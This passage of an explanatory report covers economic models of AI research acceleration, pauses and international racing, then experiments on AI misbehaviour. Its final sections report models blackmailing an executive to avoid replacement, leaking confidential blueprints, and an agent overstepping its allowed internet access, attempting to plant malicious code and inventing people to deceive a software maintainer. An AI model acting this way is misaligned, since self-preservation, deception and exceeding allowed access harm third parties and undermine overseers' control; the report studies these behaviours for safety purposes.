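On this basis the elasticity was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes. But Whitfill and Wu also tried counting experiments instead of raw compute. A useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the training of a leading model, and leading models have grown enormously. The cost of an experiment therefore rose faster than wages, even though computing became cheaper. With this change the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity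 of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what researchers need from their chips. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and assumed that this ratio held for every company in every year. They warn that the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but the discrepancy shows that outsiders know little about the ratio on which the calculation depends.

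Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, between the two cases. More labour then always helps, but each addition helps less than the last. If the true value is well below 1, their model overstates how long the loop could keep going.

People could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) distinguishes two ways in which better technology helps with research. Efficiency means getting more AI research out of each chip, and capability means reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. The distinction matters because research tasks depend on one another. If a project takes 100 days and ten of them need a person, infinitely fast AI could cut it to ten days, but no further until AI could also do some of the person's work. The paper leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it does not resolve the conflict between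 Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

All of this concerns a future in which AI does the whole of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is already enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on a common scale, and write the condition as a product:

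return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the ratio they put at 1. They use 6.5 for the last term, based on studies of how capability rises with compute. The condition then holds if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. They estimate that the real figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents launched, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

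Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Each point raises research productivity by 9 percent, so the doubling makes research about one and a half times as productive. But with a return to research of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much effort. AI supplies only part of the extra effort, so progress would slow down unless the company also added people or chips.

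AI companies do add many people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop, in which better models earn more money, which pays for more compute, which improves the models further. If their condition isn't met, AI could not sustain an acceleration on its own, but it may still be speeding up progress considerably.

The calculation is also sensitive to its inputs. The assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of tenfold a year for all stages together. Substituting this estimate alone lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 7, below the estimated 9 percent. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the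 9 percent figure has been increasing and that they cannot rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Any acceleration from automated AI research might be narrow or temporary. AI helps most where a computer can easily check the answer, such as making a program run faster. Some of these improvements are limited. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. Progress could then speed up briefly and stall at whatever part of the work AI does badly. AI could also become extremely good at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at running a business or a laboratory. The danger from a misaligned AI would depend greatly on which abilities had improved.

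### What AI companies have measured

Most published measurements show how much work AI does, not how much faster AI improves. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was writing over 80 percent of the company's merged code, up from a few percent before its coding tool came out in early 2025. It also said that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as they had a few years earlier. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa replied that these figures show a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". He has a point about the code, because a programmer can solve the same problem in 50 lines or 500. Eight times as much code may therefore be much less than eight times as much progress.

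Surveys are a more direct way to ask about productivity. In a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the figure at roughly 4. The groups and questions differ, so the numbers are hard to compare. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that employees may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they take it for granted.

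In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

Anthropic also looks for an effect on the overall pace of AI progress. Chan and colleagues describe a threshold in its safety policy, which is met if two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate happen in one year. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

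These two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of about a third. AI could add more than this if it also did work that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or less if people had to spend long hours checking its output. So the share of work that AI leads could rise a long way before the pace doubled, and the pace could then increase quickly as the last human tasks disappeared.

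OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own system, and people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In a September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

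OpenAI had also said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is hard to interpret without the starting share, because the rise could have been from 0.01 percent to 1 percent or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent. The figure also measures an input to research, and a company can use much more compute for coding by AI without producing proportionately more research.

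There are few independent tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out similarly. Two papers are a tiny sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Still, the judges knew the problems extremely well, which is rare for a benchmark.

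Cunningham and colleagues find a similar unevenness in the companies' own test results. AI models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging. We would expect this pattern if AI were automating the easily checked parts of research first. The available measurements support a large and rapid increase in AI's share of the work, but not yet a loop that runs by itself.

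### Why safety research may fall behind

Faster research would be less worrying if safety research sped up by the same factor. Chan and colleagues suggest that it might not, because safety is harder to measure. Researchers can measure a model's progress in mathematics by counting correct answers, but a model that appears to give fewer dishonest answers may have become honest or only better at hiding its dishonesty. An automated researcher that gets the wrong feedback could very quickly produce a great deal of apparent progress on safety.

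This fits Cunningham and colleagues' expectation that AI will help most where results are easy to verify. It is a prediction, however, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether safety teams gain more or less from AI than other teams do. They want companies to find out, for example by asking both groups how much time AI saves them. Some safety work, such as finding a prompt that makes a model misbehave, is easy to check and might speed up as much as anything else.

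If capability research became ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast, a company would make ten years of capability progress at the old rate in one year, but only three years of safety progress. Safety would fall further behind capability despite its own speedup. Davidson thought such an acceleration might come at a particularly bad time, just as dangerous new capabilities were emerging and older alignment methods were ceasing to work.

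Institutions may not speed up at all. Chan and colleagues point out that it already takes years to understand the effects of a new technology and decide how to respond. Workers have to retrain, and a government has to consult people before it can write a sensible law. If AI progress were ten times as fast, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after what used to be twenty years of progress. A government that hurried to keep up might pass a law that was too broad or impossible to enforce. Chan and colleagues also consider that rapid progress could instead make politicians take the subject seriously, and that AI forecasting tools could help them prepare.

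Automating AI research could strengthen or weaken oversight inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap because AI systems leave detailed logs, can be monitored constantly and can help check one another's work. It could also free researchers from routine coding, leaving them more time for review. But a company might use that time to advance capabilities instead, or employ fewer researchers. The remaining staff would have more code and experiments to review, and might gradually lose the hands-on knowledge needed to spot mistakes. Each decision could also matter more if the next model were a much larger advance than usual.

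Another bottleneck Davidson mentioned in his talk is that people might insist on approving some of the AI's decisions about safety, ethics or law. The research would then have to wait for those approvals, however fast the AI systems could think. He called this potentially a very sensible bottleneck and hoped companies would want it.

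## Mathematical models of whether slowing down lowers the risk

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, names three "security factors" that determine whether people can develop advanced AI safely. Safety progress is their ability to make more capable AI systems safe. Risk evaluation is their ability to tell how dangerous the next development would be. Capability restraint is their ability to hold back development when safety requires it.

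Carlsmith argues for restraint because safety progress takes time. At each stage, people need long enough to make sure that the next stage's AI systems won't destroy humanity. AI systems could do much of the alignment research, but they would need time for it too. He complains that critics of restraint often avoid this point, and says that if they grant that humanity would survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, their plan for those scenarios is to die. He wants people to develop the capacity now to slow down if the evidence gets worse.

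He is less confident about restraint in practice. An international slowdown could concentrate power, give authoritarian governments an advantage, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He also thinks safety researchers should keep working on alignment instead of turning almost entirely to campaigning for restraint.

Economists have started to write models that estimate how much a month of restraint would improve safety, though the inputs are still guesses. Carlsmith doesn't estimate this.

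### State hazard and step hazard

The most detailed model is in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a November 2026 preprint by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked the output himself.

Gan models the danger as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not lost it yet:

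hazard = [state hazard + step hazard × pace] × e^(−safety knowledge)

State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. It grows with each month of use, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger, unfamiliar model. It adds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. The pace is the capability gained per month. Safety knowledge is the stock of methods for aligning, understanding and testing models. It lowers both hazards in the same proportion, halving them with each extra 0.69 units.

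Adding up the hazard over all the months gives the cumulative hazard, which translates into a probability:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−cumulative hazard)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, for instance, adds up to 0.12, or a probability of about 11 percent.

Suppose that developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent risk, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Suppose also that this is split evenly between state hazard and step hazard, about 0.69 each. If a company develops the same models at half the pace but learns nothing extra about safety, it spends twice as long at each level of capability. The state hazard doubles to 1.39, while the step hazard stays at 0.69. The total is 2.08, and the risk rises to 87.5 percent.

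In this example, slowing down lowers the risk only if the additional safety research removes more than a third of the total hazard, bringing it below 1.39. The threshold depends on the mix of state and step hazard. If all the hazard were state hazard, halving the pace would raise the risk to about 94 percent, and the research would have to remove half the hazard to compensate. If it were all step hazard, slowing down would not add to the risk, and any useful research would reduce it.

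Gan credits Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with the distinction between risk that builds up with time and risk that builds up with progress. According to Gan, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner also make this distinction in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026). Many disagreements about slowing down are partly about which kind of risk is larger. Someone has a reason to move through the dangerous period quickly if they worry mostly about models already in use, but not if they worry about the next training run.

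Gan's formula assigns an advance the same step hazard whether a company takes one month or ten to make it, so it leaves out the possibility that people check a hurried step less carefully. In his model, extra time helps only by letting safety knowledge build up. If hurrying also makes each step riskier, the model understates the benefit of slowing down.

### Where the 75 percent comes from

The 75 percent is a judgement, not a measurement. Gan took it from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group supposes, "for the sake of example", that going from an AI that fully automates coding to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of irreversible AI takeover. It also supposes that a good regime of outside risk assessments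 could cut the risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

Gan fits the productivity of safety research to the same two judgements, representing the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the period. For the pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, each month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, so a year of it would remove about 64 percent. The pause itself adds very little danger, because the first model is much less dangerous than the last.

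The example above requires removing a third of the hazard, which at that rate would take less than five months of additional research. Halving the pace throughout would delay completion by 18 months and lower the risk to about 43 percent. Gan does not report this case, but it follows from his formulas. The effect is large because he puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three months of full-speed development, by which stage the slower company would have had more than a year of extra research.

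Gan's reasoning is partly circular as an argument for slowing down. He starts from a judgement that a year's delay would help a great deal, uses it to work out how productive research is, and then reaches the same conclusion about delay. His model is more informative about what happens if that judgement is wrong. For example, if safety research achieves nothing, a cap on research compute that delays the final model by a year raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

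### How productive safety research has to be

Gan imagines a regulator who wants to make two promises and has to make them before anyone knows how productive safety research is. The first is that the hazard will stay within a ceiling of 0.0492 a month, which three companies share. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival could otherwise overtake.

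Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. At the fitted productivity, a company that put all its compute into safety research would need 2.9 months per halving, or about 17 months in all. The deadline allows 30 months (the original 18 plus 12). Research productivity must therefore be at least 17/30, or 57 percent, of Gan's fitted value. Below that, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

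Even at 57 percent, the company would have no compute left to develop anything. As a workable policy, Gan proposes that the company put all its compute into safety research for 12 months and then follow the full-speed development path a year late. By then it would have four times as much compute, so it could repeat the original research with an eighth of its compute instead of half and use the rest for safety research. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the fitted value. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work.

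At the 69 percent bound, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a 75 percent risk at full speed, but the two figures assume different productivities. With the fitted productivity in both cases, the risk is 2 percent under the policy and still 75 percent at full speed.

Under this policy, customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that research productivity matched the fitted value, a version with smaller losses for customers would be enough. The company would learn for 7.5 months and then divide its compute between research, safety and customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year value, but would still lose about half of the value in the first two years, and the risk would be about 8 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore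 make it possible to promise safety with less loss to customers.

These results depend on early research still being useful for later models. If half the knowledge became obsolete over the period, the learn-first policy would need research to be 7 percent more productive than the fitted value. Amodei's comparison of early models to bacteria suggests that the loss could be severe. Gan tests a case where half the knowledge becomes obsolete but research also becomes three times as productive as models improve. The best time for a 12-month pause then moves from the start of the period to month 9.2. But waiting lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent, because the later pause leaves the earlier months unprotected.

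More generally, another month of pause is worthwhile when

knowledge gained × hazard still ahead > hazard of standing still

At the start of Gan's scenario, the left side is about 0.119 and the right side is about 0.002. The balance shifts as models improve, because the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains ahead. At the usual level of safety research, pausing does more harm than good after month 15.9. This result assumes that the danger ends when development is complete. If a finished model stayed dangerous, late safety research would do more good.

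### Which way of slowing down works best

Gan also compares six rules. Compute floors reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. A safety floor moves compute from customers to safety without slowing development. The compute freed by a pause can go to safety research or to customers. A risk ceiling slows development whenever the hazard would exceed a limit. A model lag requires companies to use only older models for AI research.

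The figures below are percentage risks of catastrophe. Gan adjusts every rule except the safety floor to use up to a year of delay, and holds the full-speed risk at 75 percent in the middle column. The last column comes from a second November preprint, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which uses slightly different settings for some rules.

| Rule | No rival | No rival, safety research a quarter as productive | Rival racing |
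|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75 | 75 | 80 |
| Compute floors | 16 | 60 | 41 |
| Pause, freed compute to safety | 20 | 54 | 29 |
| Safety floor | 46 | 68 | 57 |
| Pause, all compute to customers | 63 | 69 | 71 |
| Risk ceiling | 65 | over 99 | 97 |
| Model lag | 68 | 87 | 87 |

The safety floor cuts the risk from 75 to 46 percent without slowing development, which counts against regulating only speed. In this model, how a company uses a pause affects the risk more than how long the pause lasts. The two pauses delay development equally, but one leaves a risk of 20 percent and the other 63 percent.

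The risk ceiling does surprisingly badly because it slows development late in the period, when the models are already dangerous, and a moderate monthly hazard then accumulates over many months. A hazard held at 0.0492 for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent risk. Weaker safety research would lengthen the delay, to 25 months at half the fitted research productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Compute floors and pauses have fixed dates regardless of research progress, but their effect on risk is uncertain.

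The AI Futures Project, by contrast, says that slowing down matters most late, because the danger is greater then and smarter AI systems can do more useful safety work. It thinks well-run risk assessments would be better than fixed shares of compute, though harder to administer. The disagreement about timing depends largely on whether safety research becomes more productive as models improve. Gan assumes in his main scenario that it doesn't. When he lets productivity triple over the period, the ceiling cuts the risk by 65 percentage points, slightly more than the compute floors do.

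His ceiling is also crude, since a company can respond only by slowing down and moving the freed compute to safety. The AI Futures Project wants assessors to reward other precautions too, such as withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer design. The table therefore gives little evidence about how a more flexible ceiling would perform.

### Compute that accumulates during a pause

Data centres keep growing while a company pauses. Many people worry that this would create a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing capacity that lets AI progress jump ahead when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement collapsed, the spare compute it left behind could lead to a very fast takeoff. Carlsmith worries that the jump could harm a society that had not adapted to the progress that had built up. According to Gan, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*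 (2026) also lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

Gan tests the objection in the case least favourable to pausing, in which safety research achieves nothing. He assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A company that pauses for 12 months at the start therefore resumes with four times the compute and finishes only 5.2 months late.

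The pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because people live with the first model for another year. But the company then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause, which lowers the hazard by 0.201. Under these assumptions the overhang is an advantage, and the pause reduces the risk by 4.7 percentage points even though nobody has learned anything.

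A pause that starts too late raises the risk. For a pause starting at month 12.8, waiting adds as much danger as the faster finish removes, and a 12-month pause starting at month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points. An early pause lowers the risk only if later models are much more dangerous to have around than early ones. If every model had the same state hazard, the pause would raise the risk by lengthening the whole period.

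The favourable result depends even more on the assumption that step hazard is the same at any speed. Gan notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the possibility that danger rises more than proportionally with speed. In the example with 0.69 of each kind of hazard, doubling the pace cuts state hazard to 0.35. If step hazard stays at 0.69, the risk falls from 75 to about 65 percent. But if taking the same steps twice as fast makes them twice as dangerous, step hazard rises to 1.39 and the risk to about 82 percent.

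People who fear an overhang usually have this second case in mind. They expect a sudden jump to leave too little time to test each new model or prepare the public, and Gan's formula doesn't account for either problem. His calculation shows that spare compute doesn't necessarily make a pause dangerous, but it can't rule out the danger.

A regulator could also prevent the jump by limiting how much of the new compute a company may use for research after the pause. Gan's learn-first policy does this by cutting the research share to an eighth. The limit would have to stay in force after the pause, and an agreement that had just collapsed could not enforce it.

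### Racing against a rival

In the models so far, the rival is only a deadline. In racing models such as *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the rivals make their own strategic choices. People often compare these races to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither rushes than if both do.

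Carlsmith thinks this comparison may be too pessimistic. Suppose your country faces a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60 percent chance if its competitor does. If the competitor is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too. But if the chance is only 10 percent when neither rushes, going slowly may be better for you as long as the competitor does the same.

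The preference can be quantified by giving extinction a value of 0 and a surviving world led by your country a value of 1. Carlsmith supposes that if both countries go slowly, the surviving world is somewhere between one led by you and one led by your competitor. Rushing alone is worth 0.5. If we use the midpoint for the surviving world, going slowly together is worth more than that as long as a world led by your competitor has a value above about 0.11. Rushing is the better choice only if you think such a world is almost as bad as extinction.

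This makes the situation a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do the same. A country that expects its competitor to rush may therefore rush too, and so cause the race it fears. Carlsmith adds that the argument fails if one government does not believe in the danger, since it would rush whatever the other did.

Gan asks how long a leading country could slow down alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. China's progress depends partly on copying from American models and algorithms, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. It slows down as it gets closer and catches up after 12 months. Gan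 fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's one-year estimate, so the result is not independent evidence for that estimate.

If both countries race in this model, the global risk is 80 percent. It falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months and uses the freed compute for safety research. If better security halved the rate at which the follower learned from the leader, the leader could pause for about 15 months, which would lower the risk to 18 percent.

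Some domestic rules increase the global risk when a rival is racing. The risk ceiling raises it from 80 to 97 percent, and the model lag raises it to 87 percent. Both rules reduce the danger from the leader's own models when Gan ignores the rival. But they also slow the leader near the end, which gives the follower time to develop very capable models with less safety research behind them. This is a serious objection to judging a national rule only by its effects at home.

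All these figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when either one completes the most advanced model, for instance because the winner protects everyone. If the follower keeps developing to the end regardless, the risk is 99 percent when both race and still 94 percent when the leader pauses. The case for a unilateral pause in this model therefore depends heavily on what the winner could do to make its rival safe.

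### How long an agreement could last

Two countries that pause together do not lose ground to each other. In Gan's model, a 24-month mutual pause with safety research leaves a risk of 7 percent if the first country to finish ends the danger, and 79 percent if it does not. But each country could cheat, and growing compute makes cheating easier over time. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. If it broke the agreement after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months, even though the visible gap between the countries had not changed.

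Gan works out when this would make an agreement fail. In his example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2. A country whose cheating is caught in time gets only 1.0, because the other country restarts its own programme. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent.

Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The best monitoring they would pay for takes 18 months on average to find a secret programme and has a 32 percent chance of finding one within 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer agree to pay for enough monitoring.

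The date when the agreement ends is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. A verified commitment to equal safety research extends it to month 25.5. Gan says he had no evidence to guide his choice of some of the national values. The risks in this game are also milder than those in the 75 percent scenario. With that scenario's risks, the leader would at first be too afraid of a race to restart its programme, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

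In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader then restarts and reaches the final model first. This conflicts with his assumption that overtaking the leader would be a decisive victory. This kind of cheating would achieve little if only finishing first mattered.

He also assumes a prisoner's dilemma, whereas Carlsmith describes a stag hunt. The difference comes largely from how dangerous they assume it is for one country to advance alone. Gan's example puts the risk at 20 percent, and Carlsmith's puts it at 50 percent. At 50 percent, Gan's formula gives a secret advance a value of 1.7, compared with 2.5 for restraint. A government that believed the risk was this high would have no reason to cheat, and the agreement would need much less monitoring. In Gan's formula, the incentive to cheat disappears once the risk exceeds 34 percent.

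Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argued against racing in a 2025 paper, discuss cooperation, enforcement and deterrence as alternatives. Gan notes they also recognise that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary. He calculates when deterrence would stop working, but the date depends on payoffs he chose for illustration.

### The cost of delay

A delay also postpones any benefits from AI. Of these, Gan measures only the services that AI companies sell, and reports them separately from the risk without weighing one against the other. Gan cites two papers by Charles Jones of Stanford, who has studied that tradeoff. They are *The AI Dilemma* (2024), on how much existential risk people should accept for the growth AI could bring, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

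Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on the risk at full speed, as a rough calculation with Gan's figures shows. Suppose someone cares only about AI services over the next five years, and that a catastrophe would destroy nearly all of their value. More than nine-tenths of that value comes after the second year, so even a catastrophe late in the 18 months would wipe out most of it. The learn-first policy reduces the services by 13 percent and removes almost all the risk, so it is worthwhile if the risk at full speed is above roughly 13 percent. The version that reduces them by only 4.1 percent removes most of the risk, so it is worthwhile above about 4 or 5 percent.

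At a 75 percent risk, both policies are clearly worthwhile. But Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates between 5 and 10 percent, and in that range the person in this example would accept only the shorter policy. The level of risk therefore affects the case for delay, though it doesn't change Gan's productivity bounds, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion.

Someone who also cares about people in later centuries would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk, since extinction would prevent all those people from ever living. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept only a shorter one, because some of them could die before a delayed treatment arrived. Bostrom's 2026 paper, subtitled *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, takes this narrower view. Gan takes from it the point that a later pause can be worth more than an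 early one, because stronger models may make safety research more productive.

Other economists start from uncertainty about the danger itself. According to Gan, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how society should adopt a technology while still learning about its harms in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). Gan also reports that Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo show in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the different ways people might learn about a technology's dangers.

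Gan's regulator, by contrast, knows how dangerous each model would be without safeguards and is unsure only about how well safety research works. It must choose its rule before finding out. These assumptions favour doing a lot of safety research at the start. If people will instead learn during development whether the danger is real, they have more reason to start with a limit they can tighten or relax, and less reason to commit to a fixed year of waiting.

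## Controlled experiments on models given more freedom and fewer checks

Gan's model takes the danger from each AI system as a numerical input. Experiments can measure a small part of that danger, namely how often a model does something its users would forbid and whether it does so more often with more freedom or fewer checks.

An ideal experiment would give the same model the same task many times. The experimenters would randomly vary what the model could access, who supervised it and how long the supervisor had to review each action, and then count the harmful outcomes. If 1 percent of closely supervised runs and 2 percent of the others ended badly, the experimenters would need roughly 2,300 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

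That would test the multiplier reading for one model doing one job. No experiment has varied how fast a whole society automates, and no second society is available for comparison.

A check can reduce harm either because the model behaves better when it expects a review or because the reviewer catches its harmful actions. An experiment can measure only the first effect if the model is told to expect a review but none takes place.

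### Giving a model a motive

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an early experiment on unsupervised models, Anthropic researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. Each model could read the firm's messages and send its own without anyone's approval. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to have it replaced and that he was having an affair. In another, a competitor asked it for confidential defence blueprints.

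The researchers varied two possible motives for misbehaving: the threat of replacement, and a conflict between the goal in the model's instructions and the firm's plans. For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of 100 samples in which the model blackmailed the executive or leaked the blueprints.

| Model | Blackmail, both motives | Blackmail, threat only | Leak, goal conflict only |
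|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | about 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | about 0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0 | about 0 | 44 |

When neither motive was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked the documents once. The models had the same unsupervised access to email in this control condition, so access alone was not enough to cause the harm. But the researchers never varied the supervision, so their results don't show how much human approval would have helped.

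When Claude Opus 4 was instructed not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent and its leak rate from 96 to 75 percent. The written rules were therefore a weak check, particularly against leaks.

The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers kept rewriting the scenarios to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they deliberately removed the harmless ways for a model to achieve its goal. They say models preferred ethical options when they had them. At the time, the researchers knew of no such misbehavior outside experiments. All 16 models are now far behind the best available.

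### Varying freedom and oversight

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, have come closer to the ideal design. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 samples of behaviour from 23 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They used 11 simulated workplace settings and adapted part of the material from Anthropic's experiment. In one setting, a model filtering a company's email could wrongly mark a security alert about AI as spam. In another, an assistant could fail to send a message its user had asked for.

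Järviniemi and colleagues randomly and independently varied 12 features of these settings to estimate each one's effect. Some features concerned the model's possible motives, while others related more to its freedom and the checks on it, such as whether the instructions encouraged the model to act independently or to consult people, and whether the scenario implied that people would review its actions.

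They measured how much each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, or 33 percent to 50. Four features had the largest effects: giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, explicitly discouraging actions that people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Threats had less consistent effects but tended to increase misbehaviour, as they had in Anthropic's experiment. The prospect of human review had even less consistent effects, and they were less often large.

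This is mixed evidence for the multiplier reading. Encouraging models to act alone made unsanctioned behaviour more likely, but telling them to expect a review did not reliably reduce it. If that holds more widely, human checks help mostly by catching such behaviour, since expecting a review does little to deter the model. Järviniemi and colleagues did not test how much a reviewer would catch.

More capable models were more sensitive to goal conflicts, but part of the reason may be harmless. When a user asked for an urgent email under a goal conflict, recent Claude models often asked for clarification instead of sending it. This counted as unsanctioned behaviour in the experiment, although a careful human assistant might have done the same. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear trend in how much strategic considerations, taken together, explained the behaviour of more capable models.

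They also had to modify their settings, because the first versions typically produced no misbehaviour. Unlike Anthropic's researchers, they tested the changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. This makes it less likely that they tuned the settings to favour one explanation, but the settings are still unusually likely to provoke misbehaviour.

### Open internet access

In July 2026, AISI gave agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and got results it had not planned for. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models had to break into a simulated network. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters meant to block dangerous activity) to measure the models' full ability.

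In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

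That is 21 percent of runs for Mythos 5 and 3 percent for Sol, but the runs were not independent. Most of the incidents came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The nine runs therefore provide much less evidence than nine unrelated incidents would.

AISI had set out to compare two versions of the exercise, both with internet access, so it had no matching runs without it. Cutting off access would have protected outsiders whatever the agents were trying to do, because the agents could not have contacted them, but it might not have changed what the agents tried to do inside the simulation.

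The instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the instructions specified which networks the agents could attack and named several systems to leave alone, but gave no explicit rules for using the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible by permitted means. AISI thinks both problems contributed, though agents also overstepped in some runs that they could have completed properly. The agents used deception without being told to, as a step towards a goal that the evaluators had set, which resembles the "subsidiary intentions" that Samuel described.

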